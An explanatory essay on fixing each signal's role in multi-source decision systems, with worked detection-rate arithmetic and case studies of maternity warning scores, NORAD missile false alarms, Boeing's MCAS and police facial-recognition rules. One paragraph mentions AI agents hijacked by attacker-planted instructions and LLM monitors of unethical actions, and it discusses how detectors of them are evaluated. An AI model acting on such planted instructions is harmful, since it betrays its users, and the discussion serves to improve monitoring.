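# Fixed Evidentiary Roles for Signals in Multi-Source AI Decisions

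## Signals, roles and the ways of combining them

Fixed evidentiary roles are limits, set before a decision system goes into use, on how each source of information may affect its decisions, alone or in combination with others. Maternity wards use a simple version, in which midwives chart a woman's vital signs against coloured zones. One markedly abnormal reading, or two mildly abnormal ones together, triggers an alarm. In 2007, the UK Confidential Enquiry into Maternal Deaths recommended such charts for all acute obstetric admissions, though their thresholds rest on clinical consensus or expert opinion (Robbins, Shennan and Sandall, 2018, *Modified early obstetric warning scores*).

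*Maternal early warning system (MEWS) model* (Tessema, Tadese and colleagues, 2026) describes in full a chart that Ethiopian public hospitals use to decide when staff must assess a woman. A heart rate between 100 and 130 is yellow, and one above 130 is red. A systolic blood pressure between 150 and 160 is yellow, and one of 160 or more is red. If a woman has a heart rate of 115 and is otherwise normal, staff repeat the observations within 30 minutes. If her blood pressure is also 155, she has two yellows and staff must assess her. They must also assess her if her only abnormal reading is a heart rate of 135, because one red is enough.

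England's newer national score has the same structure in points. Each of six vital signs scores 0, 1 or 2, and staff escalate at a total of 2, so one extreme reading or two mild ones are enough to trigger escalation. Gerry, Bedford and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a national maternity early warning score*, took the cut-offs from measurements of healthy pregnancies but kept the existing points, because clinicians know them and often add them up by hand. For most signs, a reading beyond the 5th or 95th centile scores 1, and a reading beyond the 1st or 99th scores 2. In April 2026 the score was in use in 54 of 120 English trusts, and Scotland was preparing to replace its colours with it, according to Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *National Maternity Early Warning Score (MEWS) implementation webinar* (2026).

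### The four roles

A signal is one source's output on the question the system must decide, such as a sensor reading, a classifier's score or a human report. A *sole trigger* is a signal that may cause the action by itself, such as a red reading. A *corroborating signal*, such as a yellow reading, counts towards the action only when another signal also supports it. An *escalating signal* may only send a case on for closer examination. A lone yellow reading also has this role, since it leads only to a second set of observations.

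A *veto signal*, by contrast, can stop an action that other signals support if it is absent or contradicts them. The maternity charts have no veto signal, so a normal blood pressure does not cancel a heart rate in the red range.

A signal's role depends on the action, so calling a monitor a sole trigger means little without saying what it triggers. In the Ethiopian hospitals, a red reading was a sole trigger for bedside assessment. Any emergency surgery or transfer to intensive care came after staff had examined the woman and a senior obstetrician had reviewed her, so for those decisions even a red reading only escalated the case.

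### Fixed roles and learned fusion

In a system with fixed roles, the designers decide before use what each signal may do alone and in combination. The alternative is learned fusion, which combines the signals with weights or a model fitted to data. The designers collect past cases with known outcomes, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that best separate the real events from the rest. In logistic regression, a standard method, the system multiplies each signal by its weight, adds the products and acts when the sum passes a threshold.

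Fixed roles and learned fusion can use the same formula. The maternity rule, for example, is a weighted sum, with 2 for a red reading, 1 for a yellow one and a threshold of 2. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026), a survey of sensor networks, classifies a rule as statistical if its weights are derived from a probability model, learned if they are estimated from labelled cases, and heuristic if somebody picked them by judgement, though the formula may be the same in all three cases. Fixed roles and learned fusion differ in where the weights come from and whether new data may change them. If refitting raised the weight of a yellow heart rate from 1 to 2, a mildly fast pulse could trigger the rule on its own, though nobody had decided that it should. Learned fusion allows that change, which may well be an improvement if the data are good, but fixed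 roles do not.

Some AI systems also use fixed roles, though sometimes not under that name. In *Split the Labor*, Wu (2026) describes a working system in which a language model reads many sources one at a time and proposes a label from each. A source of adequate length contributes 1.0 if its label comes with a grounded rationale and 0.3 if it doesn't. The system asserts the label once the sum reaches 1.0, which takes either one source with a grounded rationale or four without. The developers chose these numbers by hand and never fitted them to data, a choice Wu criticises.

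Roles usually operate on yes-or-no outputs. Abdelkader and colleagues note that reducing an observation to a single bit discards some of the information from the sensor and generally makes detection worse, most of all when the underlying measurement is noisy. For example, heart rates of 131 and 180 are equally red on the chart. A learned model can treat them differently, as can a hand-built rule that uses graded evidence scores (the logarithm of how many times likelier an output is if the event is real than if it is not).

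### Two errors, and two causes of error

However it combines its signals, a system can raise a false alarm by acting when nothing has happened, or miss an event by failing to act when something has. The *detection rate* is the share of real events on which the system acts, so the share it misses is one minus the detection rate. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of non-events on which it acts. Loosening a threshold raises both rates. Neither rate means much without the other, since a system that always acts has a detection rate of 100%.

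People who receive alarms also tend to care about the *positive predictive value* (called precision in machine learning), which is the share of alarms that are real.

Signals can be wrong because of noise or spoofing. Noise is unintended error, such as that caused by a loose electrode or a badly lit image. We can measure how often it occurs in past cases and expect a similar rate under similar conditions. Spoofing is deliberately feeding false data into a signal, and it has no stable rate. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) distinguishes attacks on what the sensors observe, on the sensors themselves, and on the reports they send. Attackers also adapt, as in one of the contests Kallas models, where the network discards measurements that look forged and the attacker adjusts the strength of the forgery to get it through.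 A signal that fires wrongly on 0.1% of ordinary non-events may fire wrongly on every case that an attacker selects. The formulas below cover only noise.

### AND, OR and k-of-n

Suppose there are *n* signals, each of which either fires or stays silent. Signal *i* fires on a share dᵢ of real events and a share fᵢ of non-events. We also assume that among real events, whether one signal fires does not affect the probability that another does, and likewise among non-events. Kallas gives the whole system's detection rate D and false-alarm rate F under the usual counting rules.

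Under the AND rule the system acts only if every signal fires, and the individual rates multiply:

D = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ

F = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

Under the OR rule the system acts if any signal fires. It misses an event only when all the signals miss it, so the miss rates multiply instead:

D = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₙ)

F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

The k-of-n rule requires at least *k* signals to fire. If all of them share the same rate *d*, the detection rate is a sum over every number *j* of firing signals from *k* to *n*:

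D = Σ (n choose j) × dʲ × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ʲ

"n choose j" is the number of ways to pick *j* signals out of *n*. The formula for F is the same, with *f* in place of *d*. AND is the case k = n, and OR is the case k = 1. If the signals have different rates, the formula doesn't apply, and one has to calculate the probability of each qualifying combination and add them up.

These rules give every signal the same role. OR makes each one a sole trigger, AND gives each one a veto, and a *k*-of-*n* rule with *k* strictly between 1 and *n* makes each one corroborating. The maternity rule mixes roles by nesting one counting rule inside another. It is met by any red reading OR any two yellow ones.

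### A worked example

Suppose signal A is strict and signals B and C are looser. A detects 60% of real events and fires on 0.1% of non-events. B and C each detect 80% and fire on 2%. One case in 1,000 is a real event, so a million cases contain 1,000 events and 999,000 non-events. Event rates of this order occur in practice. *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection* (Arnolds, Carey and colleagues, 2022) reports 43 deaths or transfers to intensive care among 19,611 obstetric patients, about one in 456.

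Make A a sole trigger, and B and C corroborating signals, so that the system acts on "A alone, or B and C together". B and C both fire on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of real events and on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of non-events. The OR formula then combines that pair with A:

D = 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.64) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.856

F = 1 − (1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.0004) ≈ 0.0014

In a million cases, the system detects 856 events and raises about 1,398 false alarms, so its positive predictive value is 856 / (856 + 1,398), or 38%.

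If any one signal may trigger the action, the system misses only those events that all three miss:

D = 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.984

F = 1 − 0.999 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.0406

For "any two", four combinations qualify: A with B only, A with C only, B with C only, and all three.

D = 0.096 + 0.096 + 0.256 + 0.384 = 0.832

F = 0.0000196 + 0.0000196 + 0.0003996 + 0.0000004 ≈ 0.00044

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Events detected per million cases | False alarms per million cases | Positive predictive value |
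|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 98.4% | 4.1% | 984 | 40,520 | 2.4% |
| A alone, or B and C together | 85.6% | 0.14% | 856 | 1,398 | 38% |
| Any two | 83.2% | 0.044% | 832 | 439 | 65% |
| All three | 38.4% | 0.00004% | 384 | 0.4 | 99.9% |

With the same figures, if A triggers the action but B can veto it, the system detects 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of events and raises only about 20 false alarms per million cases. If B can only escalate, it causes no false alarms by itself, but someone must look more closely at the 20,780 cases per million that it escalates, of which 800 are real.

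These results all assume that the signals are independent. If B and C share a cause of error, they will fire together on non-events at a rate higher than 0.02 × 0.02, and the calculated false-alarm rates of the rules that rely on their agreement will be too low.

### Why rare events make most alarms false

"Any one" looks like a good detector by its own rates: it catches 98.4% of events and stays quiet on almost 96% of non-events. Yet 41 of every 42 alarms are false. The reason is that each real event comes with 999 non-events, every one of which is an opportunity for a false alarm. With p for the share of cases that are real,

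positive predictive value = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Half the alarms are real when pD equals (1 − p)F. If one case in 1,000 is real, F must be no more than D/999 for at least half the alarms to be real, which is about 0.1% even for a perfect detector. "Any two" meets that standard, and "A alone, or B and C together" narrowly misses it. If one case in ten were real, the positive predictive value of "any one" would be 73% instead of 2.4%, with the same signals.

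*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors that predict unethical actions before they occur, calls this trap the base-rate fallacy, its name in psychology. Under the assumption that 8% of cases are bad, no tested model both caught at least three quarters of the bad cases and kept its positive predictive value at 70% or above.

The problem can be hard to see in published test results. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for AI agents acting on an attacker's planted instructions, and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then tested a detector of their own that ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one about 88% of the time. When 2% of sessions were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every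 true one. By the formula above, its positive predictive value would be around 80% on a test set where half the sessions are attacks, and 0.4% where one session in 1,000 is an attack. The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless sessions are in the test. Changing only the share of them that resemble attacks moved the positive predictive value at the 2% attack rate between 3.9% and 11.7%.

The "all three" rule has the highest positive predictive value in the table but misses most events, so a higher value alone does not make a rule better. The choice depends on how many false alarms come with each extra detection. Moving from "any two" to "A alone, or B and C together" adds the cases in which A fires and neither B nor C does. This detects 24 more real events per million cases and adds 959 false alarms, about 40 for each event gained. The ratio is high because B and C would each have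 detected 80% of real events, so when neither fires, there is strong evidence that A is wrong. Moving from there to "any one" adds about 306 false alarms per additional event.

In this example, making A a sole trigger is therefore worthwhile if missing an event is more than 40 times as bad as acting on a false alarm. That ratio is easy to accept when the action is a visit from a midwife, but much harder to accept when it is an operation. False alarms can also do more harm each as they become more frequent, because people who receive too many begin to ignore the real ones.

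## The case for fixing each signal's role in advance

People who favour fixed roles make four claims. A fixed role limits the damage one bad signal can do. Designers can set it without examples of the disaster they fear, which may never have happened. Inspectors can check it before the system goes into use. And when the system acts, the role shows which rule allowed the action and who had to apply it.

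The claim about damage can be made exact, but only once the signals are on a common scale.

### Evidence scores

The evidence score provides that scale. An output's score is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is the share of real events that produce the output divided by the share of non-events that produce it. A positive score counts towards the event, a negative one counts against it, and zero makes no difference.

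For the strict signal A and the looser signals B and C of the earlier example, the scores are:

A fires: ln(0.6 / 0.001) = ln 600 = 6.40

A is silent: ln(0.4 / 0.999) = −0.92

B or C fires: ln(0.8 / 0.02) = ln 40 = 3.69

B or C is silent: ln(0.2 / 0.98) = −1.59

An alarm from A is much stronger evidence of a real event than one from B, because A so rarely gives false alarms. But A misses 40% of real events, so no alarm from A is weaker evidence that nothing happened than no alarm from B.

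If the signals are independent, the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. When A fires and the other two do not, the total is 6.40 − 1.59 − 1.59 = 3.22.

The total determines how far to revise the odds. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power 3.22 gives 25, so this combination is 25 times as likely in a real event as in a non-event. The odds of a real event were 1 to 999 and are now 25 to 999, or about 1 to 40. This matches the case counts, since in every million cases A fires alone in 24 real events and 959 false alarms.

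Suppose the system acts when the total is at least 3, which means odds of about 1 to 50 or better. If the scores are right, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate detects more events. Now suppose the designers cap A's contribution at 5.

| Signals that fire | Total score | Total with A capped at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.09 | −4.09 |
| B only, or C only | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| A only | 3.22 | 1.82 |
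| B and C | 6.46 | 6.46 |
| A and B, or A and C | 8.50 | 7.10 |
| All three | 13.77 | 12.38 |

Without the cap, the system acts on A alone, or on B and C together. With the cap, it needs any two signals, so A can corroborate another signal but can no longer trigger action by itself.

### A role as a cap

A signal's role therefore depends on its cap relative to the threshold. In this example, A is a sole trigger if its cap is 6.18 or more, because it has to outweigh the silence of both B and C and still reach the threshold of 3. With a cap between 0.90 and 6.18, A can trigger the decision with support from B or C, but not alone. With a cap below 0.90, A never changes the decision and can at most send a case for a closer look. If the designers lower the threshold to 1.5, A becomes a sole trigger again, even with its cap of 5.

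Designers can give a signal a veto by assigning a large negative score to its silence. If they scored A's silence at −5 instead of −0.92, B and C together would bring the total to only 2.38, too low for the system to act without A.

A missing signal from B counts against the event if B is working, but adds nothing either way if B has broken down and the system has detected the fault. In that second case, A capped at 5 brings the total to 5 − 1.59 = 3.41, which is enough to trigger action on A alone. The designers may not have intended this. To prevent it, they must either cap A below the threshold itself or write a rule for breakdowns.

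Capping A at 5, although its alarm is worth 6.40, limits the damage if A becomes less reliable. On the figures given, the cap does more harm than good if a missed event is more than 40 times as bad as a false alarm. But the figure of 6.40 depends on A's false-alarm rate staying at 0.1%. If the rate rose to 0.125%, an alarm from A alone would no longer justify action even by the system's own threshold. If A jammed and fired on every case, a system that acted on A alone would raise 999,000 false alarms per million cases. The capped system would still need B or C as well, and would raise about 39,600.

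Designers can choose the cap by asking what would happen if A were wrong, without knowing how often it is wrong. That is useful when nobody has yet seen the event.

### Two kinds of sensor for missile warning

No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on the United States, so the designers of its warning system had no past attacks to learn from. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) describe a system that uses two kinds of sensor. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars track the missile itself minutes later. The military calls this dual phenomenology because the sensors respond to different physical effects. A rocket-like heat source on the Earth's surface may cause a false satellite detection, but it is unlikely to produce a radar track as well.

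A single detection could only escalate the matter to duty officers at four command posts, who held a "missile display conference". If the commander of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, thought a threat was possible, more senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference". The last step was a "missile attack conference", which included the president.

Senators Hart and Goldwater report 3,703 routine display conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and another 147 to examine possible threats to North America. They also count four threat assessment conferences, one called after a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a launch. No missile attack conference had ever taken place. Analysts could use such records to estimate how often the sensors gave false indications, which is the denominator of the ratio in an evidence score. For the numerator, they had data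 from Soviet test launches, whose infrared signatures the satellites used for comparison, but none from an actual attack.

Two of the false alarms in that period started outside the sensors. On November 9, 1979, test data simulating a mass attack got into the live warning computers, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, includes an account by Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defence secretary. In his account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told that 250 missiles were on their way, then that there were 2,200. One minute before he meant to call the president, he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. During the alarm, ten fighters took off, as did the president's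 emergency command aircraft, without him on board.

On June 3, 1980, at about 2:26 a.m., the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. After that, the Pentagon's command post received false indications too. A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment was randomly putting 2s into messages where the missile count should have been zero. The same thing happened on June 6, when NORAD recreated the conditions to find the fault.

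Requiring two kinds of sensor does not protect against this kind of fault, because a computer that handles data from both can produce false reports from both. The error came to light because the satellites, and the radars that watched for submarine missiles, also sent their data directly to all four command posts, where the direct displays showed nothing. Hart and Goldwater add that the false reports followed no plausible pattern of attack and differed from one post to another. All the posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong.

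After the June alarms, the Air Force changed the role of NORAD's message. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, so the message alone was enough to have them start their engines. The new orders required the officer, in most conditions, to corroborate the message with data coming directly from the sensors.

The alarms also tested the claim that fixed roles show who is answerable. Until then NORAD could not see what its equipment was sending to the other posts, so the command responsible for the warning did not know it had given one. NORAD added a display of outgoing messages, and GAO reports that its commander then had to release every warning. Hart and Goldwater also wanted the people who judge whether an attack is under way to stay separate from those who respond to it.

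Later rules are more explicit. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the successor to Strategic Air Command. Under the instruction, the NORAD commander assesses attacks on North America, and regional commanders assess attacks on US forces and allies in their areas. If a regional command cannot make its assessment, Strategic Command does so instead.

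Confirmation stopped these alarms from going further, but a few successes in relatively quiet conditions are weak evidence of how it would work in a crisis. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the data correctly at every stage. However, GAO told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

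### The Boeing 737 MAX

The designers of the 737 MAX fixed a signal's role in advance and got it wrong. The aircraft's engines are larger and further forward than the previous model's, so in some manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall, the control column would have felt lighter than US regulations allow. Boeing added software called MCAS, which makes the column feel heavier by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS acted when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, passed a threshold. The aircraft had a sensor for that angle on each side of the fuselage, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS.

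Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), identified false data from a single sensor on each aircraft as the common link, though it reported before the Ethiopian investigators had finished. A repair shop had mis-calibrated the Lion Air sensor, and nobody had noticed.

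The sensor alone could trigger MCAS repeatedly. As long as the false reading lasted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilots released the switch they were using to correct it. Each command moved the stabiliser a set amount from its current position, so the commands added up until the pilots could not counter them with the control column alone.

The sensor's role was one of nine contributing factors that the Indonesian investigators identified, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported another finding, that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when the system malfunctioned. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had met the same problem, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. But they did not fully record the problem in the aircraft's log, according to the investigators' text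 in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, so neither the maintenance staff nor the next crew had the information. Boeing had also meant to include, as standard, a cockpit message warning pilots that the two sensors disagreed, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

In the redesign, the software compares the two sensors' readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, MCAS shuts off for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on, so either sensor can now veto the action. Boeing derived the 5.5-degree threshold from the sensors' tolerances and normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft, so it did not need data from a set of crashes.

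The redesign also limits what MCAS can do. It may give only one nose-down command, of at most 2.5 degrees, each time the angle rises, and a limit on its total movement ensures that pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column. These limits reduce the harm from mistaken actions that the cap on evidence fails to prevent.

One provision covers a case like the breakdown of signal B in the example. If the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one sensor, it ignores that sensor and lets the other control MCAS alone, so a single sensor can again trigger the system, this time by design. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because the limit of one command would contain the effect.

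A veto is sensible here because one error is much more dangerous than the other. If MCAS wrongly stays off, the column feels too light in manoeuvres that the aircraft seldom makes. If it wrongly acts, it can make the aircraft hard to control. A veto could be a serious mistake where a missed event is the greater danger.

The rule is also short enough to examine case by case: the sensors agree, they disagree, one has a detected fault, or both are wrong in the same way. Boeing analysed the effects of each part's failure, traced possible accidents back to the failures that could cause them, and tested failures in simulators. The FAA reviewed the work and found no other single point of failure in the system.

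### Wrong roles, old roles and slow ones

Checks before use had not prevented the failure of the original design, however. The FAA had required Boeing to assess flight-control failures, and how pilots would respond to them, before it first certified the aircraft. After the Lion Air crash, the agency looked at the previous crew's safe landing and concluded that an average crew could recognise the fault and handle it using existing procedures. It ordered revised instructions for pilots as an interim measure, and the Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later. US accident investigators then recommended that Boeing reconsider its assumptions about how pilots react when several alerts sound at once.

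Defenders can reply that a badly chosen role is at least easy to find and change. Investigators could identify the rule that let MCAS act on one sensor, and the Air Force could identify its order to alert bombers on any indication. Boeing and the Air Force then replaced those rules without waiting for more data. This is a good argument that fixed roles make mistakes easier to correct, but a weaker argument that they prevent them. Inspectors can read a role before use and still accept it if they share the designers' mistaken assumptions, and Boeing corrected the MCAS rule after 346 deaths.

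Roles can also become outdated. The Mitchell Institute (2022), a US air-power think tank, warned that China and Russia were fielding low-flying hypersonic missiles that American ground radars cannot track in time to give warning. Hayes doubts that a system built around ballistic missiles can give early warning of cruise missiles and drones. If radar must confirm a satellite detection but cannot detect the missile in time, a signal meant to corroborate the warning will unintentionally block it.

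In the example, the "any two" rule detects 83% of events. If C stopped firing on some new kind of event, the rule would detect only 48% of those events. If B stopped as well, it would detect none, even though A would still fire on 60%. An attacker could cause the same failures deliberately by silencing signals.

The usual defence is that designers should review roles as conditions change, and the 2011 instruction has a procedure that helps. It grades each type of sensor green if it covers at least 75% of the threat area, yellow if it covers at least 25%, and red if it covers less. Commanders can therefore see when confirmation may be unavailable. But a sensor can cover the whole area and still miss a new type of missile, so someone also has to check whether it can detect an enemy's current weapons.

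Delay is harder to eliminate by design. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine may take much less. Radar confirmation comes late partly because the Earth's curvature limits what a ground radar can detect, as CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control* explains. Gates estimated that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Waiting for a second signal could use up much of that time, and an attack might meanwhile destroy the sensors and command posts the decision depends on.

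Defenders answer that different actions can have different rules. One signal may be enough to start a bomber's engines, while a nuclear launch needs much more. Hart and Goldwater thought it was prudent to send the crews to their aircraft in June 1980, because the bombers would have had only minutes to escape and the order did not commit them to an attack. The 2011 instruction makes a similar distinction. For battlefield missiles, which have short flight times, regional commanders use what it calls "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports. Warning of an attack on the United States must meet a stricter standard.

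This is the best reply to the problem of delay, but it works only if the quick action is harmless when the alarm is false. In November 1979, American fighters and a command aircraft took off in response to a false warning of attack. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters later asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and react, starting a chain reaction. A defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were equally good.

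Time pressure can also weaken the roles themselves. Under the 2011 instruction, operators in the regional warning system must take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, which guards against accidental release. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce that to one. The National Security Archive also reports a broader criticism by the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, that the requirement to confirm an attack before launching missiles became weaker once American war plans included launching them while the attack was still under way. A role fixed in peacetime protects against a false alarm in a crisis only if the people in charge still keep to it.

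## Fixed roles for AI outputs in policing and genetics

Written rules in police forces and genetics laboratories set how much a computer's output may prove. Police rules usually treat a facial-recognition match as an escalating signal, which can start an investigation but cannot justify an arrest. In genetics, a program's prediction that a DNA change causes disease was for years the weakest kind of corroborating signal. Since 2022, some predictions have counted for more because researchers measured how often they are right.

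### A match as an investigative lead

A facial-recognition search compares a picture of an unknown person, often a frame from a security camera, with a database of known faces and returns the most similar ones. Errors are more likely when the picture is dark or blurred. If the database has no photograph of that person, any match is false, even if the picture is good.

Detroit adopted a policy in 2019 that described a facial recognition match as "an investigative lead" and not a positive identification, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Maryland. The city had no policy when its police ran the search that led to Robert Williams's arrest for theft, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the ACLU, which helped represent him. Wrongful arrests also happened under written policies. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) counts at least three publicly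 known wrongful arrests in Detroit, and Metro Times reports that police made the two other than Williams's under new policies. One of those two, in 2023, was of a woman who was eight months pregnant. She said that police had wrongly charged her with carjacking, and the police chief then announced tighter rules, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

Williams settled his lawsuit in June 2024, and the new rules are attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Officers may search only with a still image, and only when investigating a robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve the first examiner's choice before it becomes a lead. To make an arrest, officers then need "additional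 independent reliable evidence" and the written approval of two commanding officers. Officers who break the rules face dismissal.

Detectives must also attach the lead report to any request for a warrant against the person it names. The report must include the original picture and list anything that might make the match unreliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. These requirements respond to one of Williams's complaints, that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application.

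### How a match contaminates a lineup

Under the Detroit rules, police cannot arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match and an eyewitness who picks the same person out of a lineup. The match largely produces the eyewitness identification, so the two are not independent signals. The software selects a person from a large database because he looks like the culprit. Police then show the witness his photograph among "fillers" who look less like the culprit, and the witness picks him because of the same resemblance.

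Invented figures can show how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the lineup. If police suspected an innocent man for a reason unrelated to his appearance, such as his car being nearby, witnesses might pick him 5% of the time. A guilty suspect is then 12 times as likely to be picked as an innocent one, which gives an evidence score of 2.5. If the software found the innocent man because he resembled the culprit, witnesses might pick him 40% of the time. The ratio falls to 1.5 and the score to 0.4, although the witness is just as careful and confident.

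Detroit's other lineup rules deal with only part of this. The officer who runs a photo lineup must not know who the suspect is, must show the photographs one at a time, and must not tell the witness that police used facial recognition. Those rules stop officers from steering the witness, but they don't change how much the suspect looks like the culprit. A more effective rule requires police to have independent evidence against someone before they put him in a photo lineup, and a match does not count as such evidence.

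ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* attributes at least seven US wrongful arrests to lineups contaminated in this way. In other cases, the only confirmation came from an officer who compared the two pictures by eye, knowing the software had matched them.

### Arrests that broke the rule

Police elsewhere have made arrests on less evidence than Detroit now requires. In 2022, police outside Atlanta arrested Randal Reid on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited. He spent six days in jail, and a facial recognition match was the only basis for suspecting him, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. He later received a $200,000 settlement.

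Someone tried to lure a 12-year-old girl at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from where Robert Dillon lived. Facial recognition software returned a "93 percent match" for Dillon, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*, and police arrested him in August 2024. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), his lawyers allege that the investigating officer treated the match as a near-certain identification and omitted evidence in Dillon's favour from the warrant application.

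A score of 93% measures how similar two pictures are, not the probability that they show the same person. If ten people in a database scored that high against a grainy image, at least nine of them would not be the person in it.

Besides the match, the police had a restaurant employee's statement that Dillon was a regular customer, which Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls unreliable. A rule against relying on a match alone does little good if almost any second piece of evidence satisfies it, so Detroit's rule requires the additional evidence to be both independent and reliable.

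Nobody in the Dillon case seems to dispute that a match alone cannot give probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, a defendant that provided the comparison, said this in its reply, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. It added that its agreement with the Jacksonville Beach police required their officers to take training.

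Dillon is one of 15 people in the United States known to have suffered such an arrest, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*. That figure is little help in judging how often police follow the rule, since some cases never become public and nobody has a national total of arrests that began with a match. A count like the one required by the Detroit settlement would help. Auditors had to review the department's arrests and warrants from February 2017 to August 2023 that followed a match, and tell prosecutors about any that rested on a match alone or on a match and a lineup.

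### The EU's two-person rule

The European Union's AI Act instead requires people to check the match. Under Article 14(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, which in effect gives each of them a veto. The rule covers remote biometric identification, which means picking a person out of a database by face, voice or another bodily trait. It doesn't cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as the face check that unlocks a phone.

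The rule has a large exception for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The rule does cover searching a media archive for a face, according to the European Commission's *Biometrics* page. A broadcaster may therefore need two people to confirm a match when a police force does not.

The two-person check can also be light. *Recital 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that one of the two people may be the system's operator and that an automatic log entry can be enough to record each verification. Both people look at the same two pictures, and a false match usually resembles the culprit. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by his solicitor Gould (2026), reports that the British officers who reviewed the match that led to his arrest noticed only that he and the wanted man were both of Asian appearance.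 Choudhury spent almost ten hours in custody. The officers who came to interview him quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also limits the police where the two-person rule does not apply. When they search recorded images, they may not make a decision that harms someone legally "based solely on" the output. This wording could still allow the problem that Detroit's rule addresses, because a match followed by a lineup is arguably no longer the sole basis for the decision.

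Neither provision applies yet. An amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed both from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The equivalent ban on relying solely on live facial recognition has applied since February 2025.

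### Grading the evidence on a gene variant

When a laboratory finds an unusual variant in a patient's DNA, it has to judge whether the variant causes disease, and doctors may choose treatment based on the answer. In 2015 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology (ACMG/AMP) published rules for making that judgement, which define 28 criteria. Evidence that a variant causes disease is graded as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong, and evidence that it is harmless has separate grades.

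Laboratories combine the grades according to a fixed list. One very strong and one strong item of evidence make a variant "pathogenic", or disease-causing, while one strong and two supporting items make it "likely pathogenic", as *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation* explains. Computer predictions could only be supporting evidence, the lowest grade, and only when several lines of computational evidence agreed.

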